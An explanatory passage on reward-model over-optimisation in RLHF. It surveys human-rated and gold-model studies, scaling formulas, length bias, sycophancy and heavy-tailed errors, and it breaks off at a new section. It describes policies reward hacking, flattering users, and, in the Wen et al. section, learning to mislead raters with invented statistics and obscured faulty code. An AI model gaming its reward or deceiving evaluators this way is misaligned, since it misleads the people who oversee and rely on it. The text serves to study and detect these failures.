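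Suppose a developer trains a policy to write cover letters and saves a copy of it, called a checkpoint, at three points in training. The reward model gives the three checkpoints average scores of 1, 2 and 3. Readers prefer their letters to a fixed set of human-written ones 55%, 65% and 58% of the time. Over-optimisation set in around the second checkpoint, after which the score kept rising but readers preferred the policy's letters less often. The third checkpoint still writes better letters than the first, so an over-optimised model can still be better than it was earlier in training.

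A proxy can overstate quality without causing the gold reward to fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that equals the gold reward plus a constant. Its scores are always wrong, but it ranks every answer correctly, so picking the highest-scoring of n answers never gives a worse result as n grows. The harm comes from errors that favour the answers training is moving towards.

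### Neighbouring problems

A reward model overfits when it learns patterns specific to its training pairs and does worse on new pairs of the same kind. Developers detect this by testing the model on held-out comparisons, without training a policy. A reward model that passes this test can still steer a policy toward bad outputs later, so, as *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) concluded, accuracy alone may not fully reflect over-optimisation.

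Reward hacking describes how an answer gets its score, whereas over-optimisation describes what happens to average quality. The two often occur together, but a policy can exploit a flaw in the reward without lowering quality. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* cites a case in which a change to a model's prompt raised a score for the quality of its rationales from 23.1% to 80.0%. The model had started to mimic the expected wording, and its precision at identifying defects neither improved nor fell.

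A badly chosen goal is a fault in the gold measure itself. In one early experiment with human feedback, a robotic hand learned to fool the people judging it by only appearing to grasp a ball. If their approval is the gold reward, the gold reward never falls, so there is no over-optimisation to measure. Stopping training earlier wouldn't have helped much, because the problem was that the judges couldn't see the hand well enough.

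In an ordinary trade-off, improving one thing people care about makes another worse. A policy that learns to refuse dangerous requests may also refuse some harmless ones, and its developer may think that worthwhile. This is over-optimisation only if the gold reward covers both helpfulness and safety and falls overall. A run that improves helpfulness and safety taken together can therefore look over-optimised to someone who measures only helpfulness.

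### What human raters found

Stiennon and colleagues used human judgements to measure over-optimisation in summarisation. They trained several policies against an earlier version of their reward model and varied the KL penalty, so that some policies stayed close to the supervised model and others moved far away. Labellers again compared the results with the Reddit posters' own summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With further optimisation, labellers preferred the policies' summaries less often than the reward model predicted. Eventually the predictions and the labellers' preferences became anti-correlated, so labellers tended to like higher-scoring policies less.

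Stiennon and colleagues include samples from a policy with a KL divergence of about 250 from the supervised model, compared with 18 and 14 for the project's two final policies. Its summary of a Reddit post about a landlord who wouldn't fix a broken fridge began "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer???" Its summaries of posts about gymnastics, a forgotten password and a flatmate's rent used much the same phrases, and most ended by begging for help. Stiennon and colleagues point out that these summaries still convey the rough gist of the posts.

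"Learning to summarize from human feedback" also tested best-of-n sampling, which generates n summaries and keeps the one with the highest score. It used n up to 2,048 and scored the summaries with three reward models and with ROUGE, which measures word overlap with a reference summary. When summaries were selected by ROUGE, quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level than with any of the reward models. A fixed program can therefore be over-optimised too if it only approximates what people want.

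These curves are the most direct evidence of over-optimisation, because people supplied the gold reward. But they cover one task and a few policies, and each extra point needed a new batch of human judgments. Measuring how the curves change with the size of the reward model or the amount of data would have taken far more labels.

### The gold-model experiment

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, got around the cost by replacing the people with another reward model. Their gold reward was the score from InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model. The experiment went as follows:

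1. A policy wrote pairs of answers to InstructGPT prompts.
2. The gold model scored both answers, and the one with the higher score always counted as preferred. This produced 100,000 comparisons, of which 10,000 were set aside for testing.
3. Gao and colleagues trained proxy reward models on the rest. The proxies ranged from 3 million to 3 billion parameters.
4. They optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using either best-of-n or reinforcement learning with PPO. In most of the PPO runs they used no KL penalty.
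5. They scored the resulting answers with both the proxy and the gold model.

Gold scores were easy to obtain here, so the gold reward could be measured along the whole of each curve. The scores were shifted so that the starting policy averaged 0, and the gold scores were scaled to have a variance of 1.

To measure how far a policy had moved, they used d, the square root of its KL divergence from the starting policy. They found that one formula fitted the gold reward under best-of-n and another fitted it under reinforcement learning:

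best-of-n: R = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·log d)

R is the gain in gold reward, and log is the natural logarithm. The coefficient a describes how quickly the gold reward rises at first under best-of-n, and b describes how strongly over-optimisation reduces it. Both depend on the reward model and the method, so the values fitted to best-of-n differ from those fitted to reinforcement learning.

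The gold reward peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, R = a·d − b·d², so the slope is a − 2b·d. Setting this to zero gives a peak at

d = a / (2b)

where the gain is a²/(4b). For reinforcement learning, R = a·d − b·d·log d, and the slope is a − b·log d − b. It is zero when log d = a/b − 1, which puts the peak at

d = exp(a/b − 1)

where the gain is b·exp(a/b − 1).

For best-of-n, the KL divergence depends only on n and equals log n − (n − 1)/n, so each distance corresponds to a number of samples. The following figures are an illustration with a = 1 and b = 0.25, not results from the experiment.

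| d | KL | Samples needed (n) | Gain in gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | about 6 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 4 | about 150 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 9 | about 22,000 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 16 | about 24 million | 0 |

The gain peaks at d = 2 and falls to zero at d = 4, but the number of samples needed rises so fast that hardly anyone would get that far. Taking the best of 1,000 answers instead of 150 takes nearly seven times as much sampling and gives slightly worse answers.

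Nothing similar slows reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues found that without a KL penalty, KL grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d grows roughly in proportion to the steps. Under their formula, the gain falls to zero at d = exp(a/b), about 2.7 times the distance at which it peaks. A run that peaked at step 1,000 would therefore return to its starting quality around step 2,700. This is only a rough calculation, but it suggests that a developer can lose the whole gain just by letting a run continue.

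The best-of-n formula has better support than the one for reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues chose it using data up to n = 1,000, then tested it up to n = 60,000, and it predicted the results well. They chose the reinforcement learning formula by trying several and keeping the one that fitted and extrapolated best. That formula can't be right for very small d, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

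### Larger reward models, more data and larger policies

Larger proxies gave better gold scores. Under best-of-n, both coefficients changed smoothly with the proxy's size. Under reinforcement learning, a single value of a fit every size, and b fell as the proxy grew. Small changes in b have a large effect on the peak because its position and height depend exponentially on 1/b. For example, with a = 1, reducing b from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from a KL of about 7 to about 20 and raises the gain at the peak from 1.36 to 1.79.

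Training proxies on more comparisons also helped, though the coefficients followed no clear pattern. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons did not change the gold score, but training once on 8,000 different comparisons improved it considerably. Gao and colleagues also found weak evidence that two proxies with the same loss on held-out comparisons are equally robust to optimisation, whether they reached that loss through model size or through more data.

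"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy started out better and gained less from training, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. The researchers had expected it to exploit the proxy sooner. They tested only these two sizes, so the result is weak evidence about much larger policies.

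### Why KL is not a fair measure across methods

A developer can't simply look up a safe KL divergence, because reinforcement learning reached its peak, and declined from it, at a far higher KL than best-of-n. Taking the best of 60,000 answers gives a KL of only about 10, and some of Stiennon and colleagues' ordinary policies exceeded that.

KL counts every change to the policy, including those unrelated to the reward. A policy that starts writing "large" instead of "big" has moved away from its starting point, though its answers are no better or worse. Another policy might change its behaviour drastically through a few targeted adjustments that add little KL. Best-of-n only picks among answers the starting policy already writes, but reinforcement learning builds each change on the last, so many incidental changes accumulate.

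Best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning look more alike when plotted against the proxy score instead of KL. Stiennon and colleagues had already found that people rated best-of-n and PPO policies with the same average reward about equally good, even though the PPO policies had moved further from the starting policy. In Gao and colleagues' results, reinforcement learning at first needed a larger rise in the proxy score to reach the same gold reward, but its gold reward peaked higher. KL is still useful for comparing runs that use the same method.

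### A gold model is not a person

Gao and colleagues say the main limitation of their experiment is that its labels come from InstructGPT's reward model rather than from people. The experiment therefore captures the mismatch between the proxy and the labels, but not the mismatch between the labels and what people actually want.

Gao and colleagues asked the policy a riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?", and recorded which answer a small proxy picked as n grew. From 10 samples it picked "A sponge", which is correct and got a gold score of 0.48. From 100 it picked an answer about a tornado, which got −0.34. From 30,000 it picked an answer about potholes, which got 0.55, the highest gold score of all. Gao and colleagues include the example to show that results on single questions are noisier than averages, but it also shows that the gold model scored the pothole answer above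 the correct one.

It is harder to tell which way such errors bias the results. The proxies and the gold model share the GPT-3 architecture, and the proxies were trained on the gold model's choices. If both overrate a confident tone, a policy that exploits this will raise both scores, and the experiment will not detect the harm. The gold model is also perfectly consistent, unlike human labellers. Both points suggest that a real reward model would go wrong sooner than these proxies did. But the gold model was not trained on answers as strange as those the policy produced late in its training, so some of the fall in the gold score may be the gold model's own error.

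Quality also rose and then fell in the human curves, so the shape isn't an artefact of using a model as the judge. The human curves don't confirm the fitted coefficients, which describe GPT-3 models judged by another GPT-3 model. A developer shouldn't use those coefficients to decide when to stop a different run.

### Replications and revisions

Later work has found the same rise and fall in quite different settings. Direct alignment methods such as DPO train no separate reward model, but *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula fits their results well when GPT-4's preferences serve as the gold reward. A quadratic in d, the form Gao and colleagues used for best-of-n, fits about equally well. The existence of a peak therefore seems more dependable than the exact formula for the curve.

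Over-optimisation also occurs with rubric-based rewards. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a policy trained with such rewards on medical questions and tested on a separate health benchmark. The gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240, then fell to about 28% by step 600, while the proxy score rose to 72%. In a similar run on science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak.

The closest recent counterpart for writing is an experiment by Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*. They trained a 32-billion-parameter gold judge to predict which of two Reddit stories had more votes, and it was right 79% of the time. They trained smaller judges on its choices, then used these to train policies to write stories, with a form of DPO that compares fresh pairs from the current policy. Some of the smaller judges gave only a verdict, while others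 reasoned first. Between the peak and the end of training, policies lost an average of 60 Elo points with verdict-only judges and 130 with judges that reasoned first. On the usual Elo scale, the gold judge would prefer the peak version's stories to the final version's about 59% of the time in the first case and 68% in the second.

When the judges reasoned first, larger policies peaked earlier. An 8-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 130 and a 4-billion one around step 320, while smaller ones were still near their best at the end of training. Gao and colleagues found that policy size hardly changed the KL at the peak. The two results are compatible, because a larger policy may reach the same KL in fewer steps. A developer who moves to a larger policy therefore can't assume the old stopping point is safe.

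The gold judge in this experiment may be unreliable. In one setting, 94% of the stories written by the policy at its peak rating began with the same line. Raychev and colleagues also had a different model compare the policies trained with the two kinds of judge. It preferred the ones the gold judge rated higher in only 42 of 80 cases, which is too close to half to confirm the gold judge's ranking.

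Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, took up the question that Gao and colleagues had left open, which is how the peak depends on the amount of data. In a simplified model where gold rewards follow a normal distribution, they prove that the gain from any policy is at most roughly

σ × √(2 × min(K, log(pM)))

where σ is the spread of the gold rewards, K is the KL divergence the policy may use, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. A policy with a small K can't favour good answers strongly enough, and one with few comparisons doesn't know which answers are good. Whichever limit is lower determines the gain. K should therefore grow in line with log M, since extra KL beyond that point brings no benefit and risks over-optimisation.

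Logarithms grow slowly. By this formula, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the best possible gain by only about 40%.

The test of this prediction used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, each trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. Each proxy chose among up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. For the smallest proxies, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward and log M explained 99.0%, so the data can't really separate the two. But √M explained only 80% and M only 57%, which is good evidence that returns to more data diminish quickly. The test involved no human raters or policy training, and it measured only the height of the peak, not how far quality falls afterwards.

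Developers can also collect new comparisons during training and retrain the reward model. Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict that splitting the same distance d into k rounds would add b·d·log k to the final gold reward, so each extra round would help less than the one before. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) used a gold model to simulate this process. Over-optimisation shrank from round to round, but the improvement began to level off after about three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained.

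In a theoretical analysis, *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) call it inevitable that quality rises and then falls for a broad class of methods that includes best-of-n. But according to *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, their analysis also allows for steady improvement, immediate decline, and decline followed by improvement. Which pattern occurs depends on how the proxy's errors relate to quality among the highest-scoring answers.

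### Detecting the turn without a gold reward

A developer training a real chatbot has no gold reward to plot. The proxy score can't show where quality starts to fall, because it rises both before and after that point. The developer needs to measure quality another way at several checkpoints, and to save those checkpoints, because the peak becomes visible only after the policy has passed it.

Fresh human ratings are the best measure. Following Stiennon and colleagues, a developer can ask people to compare each checkpoint's answers with the same fixed set of reference answers, without telling them which is which. This takes many ratings. Suppose the true preference rate falls from 65% to 60% between two checkpoints. With 400 comparisons for each checkpoint, the standard error of the difference is about 3.4 points, so a fall of 5 points could easily be chance. With 1,600 each, the standard error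 is 1.7 points, and a fall of that size is unlikely to be chance. The developer also can't detect a badly chosen goal from ratings if the raters are fooled in the same way as the people who labelled the training data.

A second reward model is much cheaper, and it can score thousands of answers from every checkpoint. If scores from the reward model used in training keep rising while the second model's scores fall, something has probably gone wrong. If both rise, the developer learns less, because the two models may share a flaw that the policy is exploiting. The second model should therefore come from a different model family and learn from different people's comparisons. The extra check by Raychev and colleagues did not meet the first condition, because its judge came from the same Qwen3 family as all their other models.

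Some researchers look for signs of over-optimisation inside the models instead. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) uses a statistic called MOP to detect reward hacking and stop training. GPT-4 judged the policies stopped this way to be better than ones trained to the end, with or without a KL penalty. GPT-4 also decided which answers counted as hacked, so the method may miss whatever GPT-4 misses. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) finds clear differences between over-optimised and normal answers in the policy's hidden states, the numbers it computes internally while reading an answer. The published illustration has eight answers of each kind, too few to show how often such a detector would raise false alarms.

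A developer can also watch for falling scores on tests that a program can check, as DeepSeek did when a coding score dropped while R1's helpfulness reward rose. This works best when the test measures the same skill as the reward. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal-reasoning model trained with GRPO whose answers could be checked for accuracy. Between steps 15 and 45, the proxy reward rose from −0.350 to −0.088, while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. By the end of training, on a larger set of 320 questions, the model got 141 wrong that it had previously got right, and corrected only 4 earlier mistakes. Its answers were 86 words longer on average and contained more citations and legal jargon, so a reader judging them by their legal style would have thought they had improved.

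Scores on checkable tests, such as mathematics, are weaker evidence of over-optimisation when a model is trained on essays and conversation. A fall in the mathematics score may only mean that training on dialogue has made the model worse at mathematics, which is an ordinary trade-off, and a steady score doesn't show that the prose is still good. Checkable tests can warn of a problem, but people still have to read the answers to find out what the warning means.

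*EvalStop* (2026) proposes automatically stopping runs whose scores on downstream tests decline. In simulation, 98% of the runs the method flagged were over-optimised, and it wrongly flagged 1.5% of the healthy runs. The 98% figure depends on how common over-optimised runs are. If only one run in a hundred were over-optimised, the same false-alarm rate would produce about three false alarms for every two correct ones, even if the method caught every over-optimised run.

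## Why the learned score and human preference come apart

A preference reward model can predict its raters badly and give high scores to answers they would reject. Even if it predicts them well, the raters may approve of answers that don't serve the people who asked. In their gold-model experiment, Gao and colleagues studied only the first problem, in which a reward model departs from its labels.

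With more comparisons and a larger network, a reward model predicts its raters' judgements more accurately, including their mistakes. It therefore still gives high scores to responses that raters approve of but that don't benefit people.

A reward model's scores can differ from its raters' preferences for four reasons: random errors in the scores, answers unlike those in the training data, features that are common in good answers but don't make them good, and rare but enormous errors. These lead to different relationships between score and quality, and not all of them can make quality fall.

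### Selection favours errors

An answer can score highly because it is good or because the reward model happened to overrate it. The highest-scoring answers are therefore, on average, both better and more overrated than the rest.

Suppose an answer's score is its true quality plus random noise. Quality and noise are independent, and both follow a normal distribution with the same variance. An answer scores 3 points above average. Since quality and noise have identical distributions, each accounts for half of those 3 points on average, so the answer is only 1.5 points better than average. Gao and colleagues give the general formula, with score and quality both measured from their averages:

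expected quality = score × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise))

If the noise had three times the variance of quality, an answer scoring 3 would on average be only 0.75 better.

The table below applies the equal-variance case to best-of-n sampling, with both variances set to 1.

| Answers sampled | Average score of the pick | Average quality of the pick | Quality with a perfect scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
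| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 3.9 |

The noise reduces the possible gain in quality by about 30% at every n, and the score always rises twice as much as quality does. Under the formula, expected quality is a fixed positive fraction of the score, so a higher score still means a better answer on average. Noise of this kind therefore never makes expected quality peak and then fall as n grows.

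Gao and colleagues concluded that noise was not the only cause, because their gold scores peaked and then fell. They suggest that noise makes the gold score rise more slowly than the proxy score from the start, and that something else causes the later decline.

### Answers unlike the training data

Unlike the noise in that example, a reward model's errors may change as the policy moves further, because the model learned from a limited range of answers and training can push the policy outside that range.

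Suppose an answer's quality depends only on its length and equals 4L − L²/2, where L is the length in hundreds of words. The reward model's training pairs contain answers of 100 and 200 words, with qualities of 3.5 and 6. The model learns the straight line through those two points, 1 + 2.5L.

| Length in words | Score | True quality |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 200 | 6 | 6 |
| 400 | 11 | 8 |
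| 600 | 16 | 6 |
| 800 | 21 | 0 |

This reward model would rank every pair of answers between 100 and 200 words correctly, so it would score 100% on held-out pairs from that range. A policy trained against it would improve until its answers reached 400 words, then get worse. At 800 words, its answers would get the highest score in the table but be no better than an empty answer.

Gao and colleagues also give length as an example. In other experiments with InstructGPT prompts, they mention, optimised policies wrote very long answers even when a short one would have been better. They expect unfamiliar answers to be the main reason their gold scores fell, and they take the smaller declines with larger reward models as a sign that larger models generalise better outside their training data. This is an interpretation, since they didn't test the causes separately, but it fits the simulations in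 which retraining the reward model on fresh comparisons reduced over-optimisation. Retraining won't reduce the loss from noise, according to Gao and colleagues' formula.

A developer can't avoid the problem by covering all possible answers in advance. Pan and colleagues point out that the number of possible texts grows exponentially with length, so even a small rewording usually produces a text the reward model has never seen. They think this helps explain why such changes can shift scores substantially. Answers may also be unfamiliar to the reward model before training has changed the policy, which would explain why Razin and colleagues' reward model did so much worse on the policy's answers than on its dataset.

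### Features that accompany good answers

A reward model can also learn the wrong reason for a preference. Informative answers tend to be long, so a reward model trained on people's choices may learn to reward length. The policy can then raise its scores by padding its answers without adding information.

On its own, this mistake has much the same effect as noise, because part of each rise in the score comes from a feature that doesn't improve the response. Human preference declines when the policy increases the feature beyond what raters like, or increases it at the expense of something useful. Unlike noise, the mistake pushes policies in a predictable direction. Policies trained on similar preferences should all produce longer or more agreeable responses, for example, and researchers can measure that.

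In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained 7-billion-parameter policies with PPO on three datasets and measured the length of their answers. The datasets were open-ended questions with human preferences, technical questions with upvotes as the preferences, and conversations with preferences generated by a model. Answers became longer on all three, and on the open-ended questions the average grew from 100 tokens to 230.

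To find out how much of the higher reward came from length, Singhal and colleagues grouped the answers by length into 20-token bands and compared rewards before and after training within each band. On the open-ended questions, improvement within bands accounted for only 2% of the gain, and the rest came from a shift towards longer answers. Improvement within bands accounted for 27% of the gain on the conversations and 53% on the technical questions, where answers had been close to the length limit from the start.

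One experiment replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded answers for being close to a target length. Language models simulating human raters compared the policy trained on length, and another trained on the learned reward, with the supervised model. On open-ended questions, they preferred the length-trained policy to the supervised model 56% of the time, and the policy trained on the learned reward 58% of the time. In conversations, the figures were 64% and 63%.

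A reward model trained on thousands of human preferences did hardly better than a word count. One possible reason, which Singhal and colleagues acknowledge, is that the simulated raters favoured long answers themselves. That can't be the whole explanation, because picking the longest of eight answers from the supervised model produced even longer conversations, which won only 52% of the time. They suggest that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive padding, so the policy lengthened its answers by making them more descriptive.

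Raters slightly preferred longer answers, choosing them in 55.7% of the open-ended pairs. But when the reward model scored eight answers to the same question, its scores had an average correlation of 0.72 with their length. Singhal and colleagues traced this to how the reward models learned. Length is easy to learn, even though it is a poor guide to people's preferences. On most training pairs, the models never became confident about which answer was better. They became confident mostly on pairs where the longer answer had won, and when they were confidently wrong, they had nearly always favoured the longer answer.

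DeepSeek balanced the lengths of chosen and rejected answers as a precaution against length bias, but Singhal and colleagues' results suggest this may not be enough. After they balanced the lengths in their conversation data, the correlation between score and length fell only from 0.67 to 0.62. On the other two datasets it fell to about zero, but the reward models also became much less accurate. Pan and colleagues still discuss length bias as a problem in 2026.

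A confident tone can also win approval that an answer doesn't deserve. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) cites earlier research in which people approved of flawed answers that were assertive or long, or that agreed with them. A reward model that scores such answers highly may be predicting its raters correctly.

### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is excessive agreement with the user. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) measured it under best-of-n sampling with the preference model used to train Anthropic's Claude 2. As n grew, the selected feedback on a piece of text agreed more with the user's stated opinion of it, and the selected answers repeated more of the user's mistakes. Selecting with a preference model adjusted to be less sycophantic consistently gave less sycophantic answers, so the original preference model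 caused at least part of the sycophancy.

Human judgment was also partly responsible, because people, like preference models, sometimes chose a well-written answer that endorsed a user's misconception over a correct one. A reward model that scores such an answer highly may be reproducing its raters' preference or exaggerating it, and the score alone doesn't show which.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) finds that preference data favours agreement less than this might suggest. It examined three preference datasets, including votes from Chatbot Arena, and took into account whether the user's claim was valid. Preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but many pairs were tied, the difference varied between datasets, and it was often largest where agreement was appropriate. The pressure towards agreement depended on the subject, the validity of the claim, the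 user's openness and how the data was collected.

This is good evidence that human preferences don't simply favour flattery. It is weaker evidence that a policy trained on them won't flatter people, because the reward model can turn a small imbalance in the data into a large one, as it did with length.

### Rare, enormous errors

Developers often add a KL penalty to keep the policy close to its reference model, hoping this will limit how much the policy can exploit the reward model. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show that whether this works depends on how often the reward model makes very large errors. The title refers to Goodhart's law, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

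A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows. Incomes are roughly heavy-tailed, but heights aren't. If someone's height in centimetres plus their income in pounds comes to ten million, that person is very rich and probably of ordinary height. Similarly, if a reward model's errors are heavy-tailed and the quality of answers isn't, an answer with an enormous score is probably of ordinary quality, with a large error accounting for most of its score.

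Kwa and colleagues prove a version of this for selection, where a developer keeps only answers that score above a threshold. If the score's error is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average quality of the kept answers returns to the average for all answers as the threshold rises without limit. Heavy-tailed error can therefore make average quality rise and then fall, which normally distributed error can't, but in the limit quality falls no lower than the average for all answers.

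Their main theorem concerns the KL penalty. Suppose the rewards of the reference model's answers are heavy-tailed and have a finite mean. Then for any reward target, however high, and any limit on KL divergence, however low, there is a policy that beats the target and stays within the limit. The proof shows how to build one:

1. Choose a very high score t.
2. Make answers that score above t more common, so that they appear with probability c/t, where c is the desired gain in reward.
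3. Scale down the probabilities of all other answers to make room.

Average reward rises by roughly c or more, because the policy has a c/t chance of getting a reward of at least t. The KL divergence is at most about (c/t) × log(1/p), where p is the probability that the reference model produces an answer with reward above t. If the reward distribution has a heavy tail, the divergence approaches zero as t grows.

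The table below gives the cost for c = 1 with three kinds of tail. The power law is heavy-tailed, with probability t⁻³ of exceeding t. The exponential and normal distributions are light-tailed.

| Score t | Share of answers above t | KL, power law | KL, exponential | KL, normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 0.37 | 0.67 | 5 |
| 100 | 1% | 0.08 | 0.94 | 50 |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.002 | 1.00 | 5,000 |

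With the power law, the policy can get the same gain in reward with almost no KL divergence from the reference by writing one vastly overrated answer in ten thousand. If true quality is light-tailed, a policy this close to the reference can't write much better answers on average. The score can therefore rise without limit while quality hardly changes. This part of the argument holds even if the error depends on quality.

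Kwa and colleagues prove, however, that when error and quality are independent and both light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, the best policy under a KL penalty can reach any level of quality if the penalty is weak enough.

The theorem implies that a policy can exploit the reward model even when its KL divergence from the reference is small. Kwa and colleagues expect that capping KL, or adjusting the penalty to hold KL at a target, often won't help if errors are heavy-tailed. But they prove only that bad policies exist near the reference, not that training will find them. They think reward and KL are more likely to both keep growing, in which case quality might still improve.

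Kwa and colleagues also checked whether two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, have heavy tails. When the larger one scored 16,000 answers written by Llama 2 7B-chat, the scores were approximately normal. It was harder to tell whether its scores for 30,000 random strings of tokens were heavy-tailed. They then searched for strings with exceptionally high scores. If a policy used the best string they found in 1% of its answers, its KL divergence would be about 13, more than that of picking the best of 60,000 answers, but its average reward would rise by less than 0.03.

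These results suggest that scores are light-tailed, at least for those two reward models. A search can cover only a tiny fraction of possible strings, so it might miss rare ones with far higher scores. Light-tailed scores are also only indirect evidence about errors, although heavy-tailed errors would normally make the scores heavy-tailed too.

If errors are light-tailed, Kwa and colleagues still have to explain why Gao and colleagues' gold scores fell. OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones, but Kwa and colleagues prefer the explanation that error and quality weren't independent. In their example, the reward model makes no errors on answers far above or below average, but its errors have a standard deviation of 2 on answers within one standard deviation of average. The errors average zero at every level of quality, yet answers that score 2 have an average quality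 of about 0.87, and answers that score 4 have an average quality of only 0.29, because nearly all of those scoring 4 are ordinary answers that the reward model overrated.

A developer could test this reward model at each level of quality, find no bias, and still get worse answers by selecting more strongly for high scores. Real reward models probably have errors that depend on the kind of answer, as the results on length and agreement suggest. Such errors therefore seem to explain the declines observed so far better than heavy tails do.

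### When raters approve of wrong answers

This section has so far treated the raters' judgments as correct. Wen and colleagues tested whether training can lead a model to mislead the raters. They used two tasks with known answers so that they could compare the raters' approval with correctness.

Wen and colleagues used PPO to train a policy to read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, pick one of two answers to a question about it and argue for its choice. The reward model was built from either Chatbot Arena votes or people's judgements of similar arguments. They trained another policy to write programs, rewarding it with a fixed rule that used only the two easiest tests for each problem, because raters in a pilot study had mostly checked code with a few simple tests.

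Raters judged the model's outputs from before and after training, on 250 questions for each task. They had three minutes for each argument and ten for each program, and earned more for correct judgements. After training, the outputs were barely more correct, but raters approved more of them and accepted wrong ones far more often.

| Task and reward | Change in approval (points) | Wrong outputs accepted before | Wrong outputs accepted after |
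|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model from Arena votes | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, reward model for this task | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

With the reward model made for the question task, raters' overall error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than the 50% expected from random guessing.

Raters used the full three minutes both before and after training, and those judging programs spent slightly longer and wrote slightly more tests afterwards, so carelessness doesn't explain the change. Error rates rose for at least 71% of the raters in every setting, not just for a few gullible people. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the policies became more accurate and misled raters far less.

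The raters' comments and the outputs show that training made the policy's arguments for wrong answers more consistent and its made-up evidence more convincing. Before training, it might begin by defending one answer and finish by defending the other. After training, one rater agreed with a wrong answer because of statistics the policy had invented. Incorrect programs became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow, and they often passed every test the raters wrote. In one case, the raters found faults only in the untrained policy's program, although it passed 58.3% of the full set of tests and the trained policy's program passed 26.8%.

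The time limits kept the raters from checking most of the evidence, because reading a 5,000-token passage properly takes about fifteen minutes. With unlimited time they would probably have caught more of the errors. The policies were also small, at 7 billion parameters, and each task had a definite right answer. But Wen and colleagues note that people who vote on chatbot answers online may spend only about a minute on each, and writing has no answer key that would expose the problem.

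### Approval and benefit in personal advice

Personal advice can please the user and still leave them worse off. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured both effects in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science*. They first tested 11 language models on requests for advice and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Forum users had judged every one of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster 51% of the time on average.

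Three experiments with 2,405 participants tested how such answers affect people. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a model that either endorsed their behaviour or disapproved of it. Those who talked to the endorsing model rated themselves about 1 point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its responses about half a point higher in quality, trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again.

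The other two experiments used imaginary conflicts in which Reddit users had judged the person to be in the wrong. The effects on people's judgement were larger, and their size didn't differ significantly between warm and neutral answers, so a developer couldn't solve the problem just by removing compliments. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who got disapproving answers apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who got endorsement.

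The endorsing model may not have left everyone worse off. In the experiment with real conflicts, no outsider judged who was at fault, and some participants may have owed nobody an apology. The study also had no neutral model for comparison, because participants tended to read neutral answers as approval. Some of the difference may therefore come from the disapproving model making people doubt themselves, rather than the endorsing model making them overconfident. The imaginary conflicts are better evidence of harm, because endorsement in those cases moved people away from what most others thought was fair. All the participants lived in the United States, and the study mainly measured what they intended to do, not what they later did.

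The experiments didn't train a reward model on these ratings, but a model that predicted them accurately would score endorsement above disapproval. The effect on a real reward model probably depends on who supplies the preferences. Participants rated advice about their own behaviour, or behaviour they imagined as their own, and each saw only one kind of answer. A hired labeller who compares two answers to a stranger's question has less reason to enjoy the flattery and can see the alternative beside it, so users' ratings probably favour flattery more than labellers' comparisons do. This matters for commercial chatbots because users can like a product more as it becomes more flattering. However, OpenAI did withdraw a sycophantic update to GPT-4o in 2025.

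## Ways of combining learned and rule-based rewards

A developer who uses both a rule and a reward model has to give the training algorithm a single number for each answer. Let c be 1 if an answer passes the rule's check and 0 if it fails, and let s be the reward model's score. The ways of combining c and s differ mainly in whether a high s can make up for a failed check.

### Choosing the reward by prompt

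The simplest method never mixes the two numbers:

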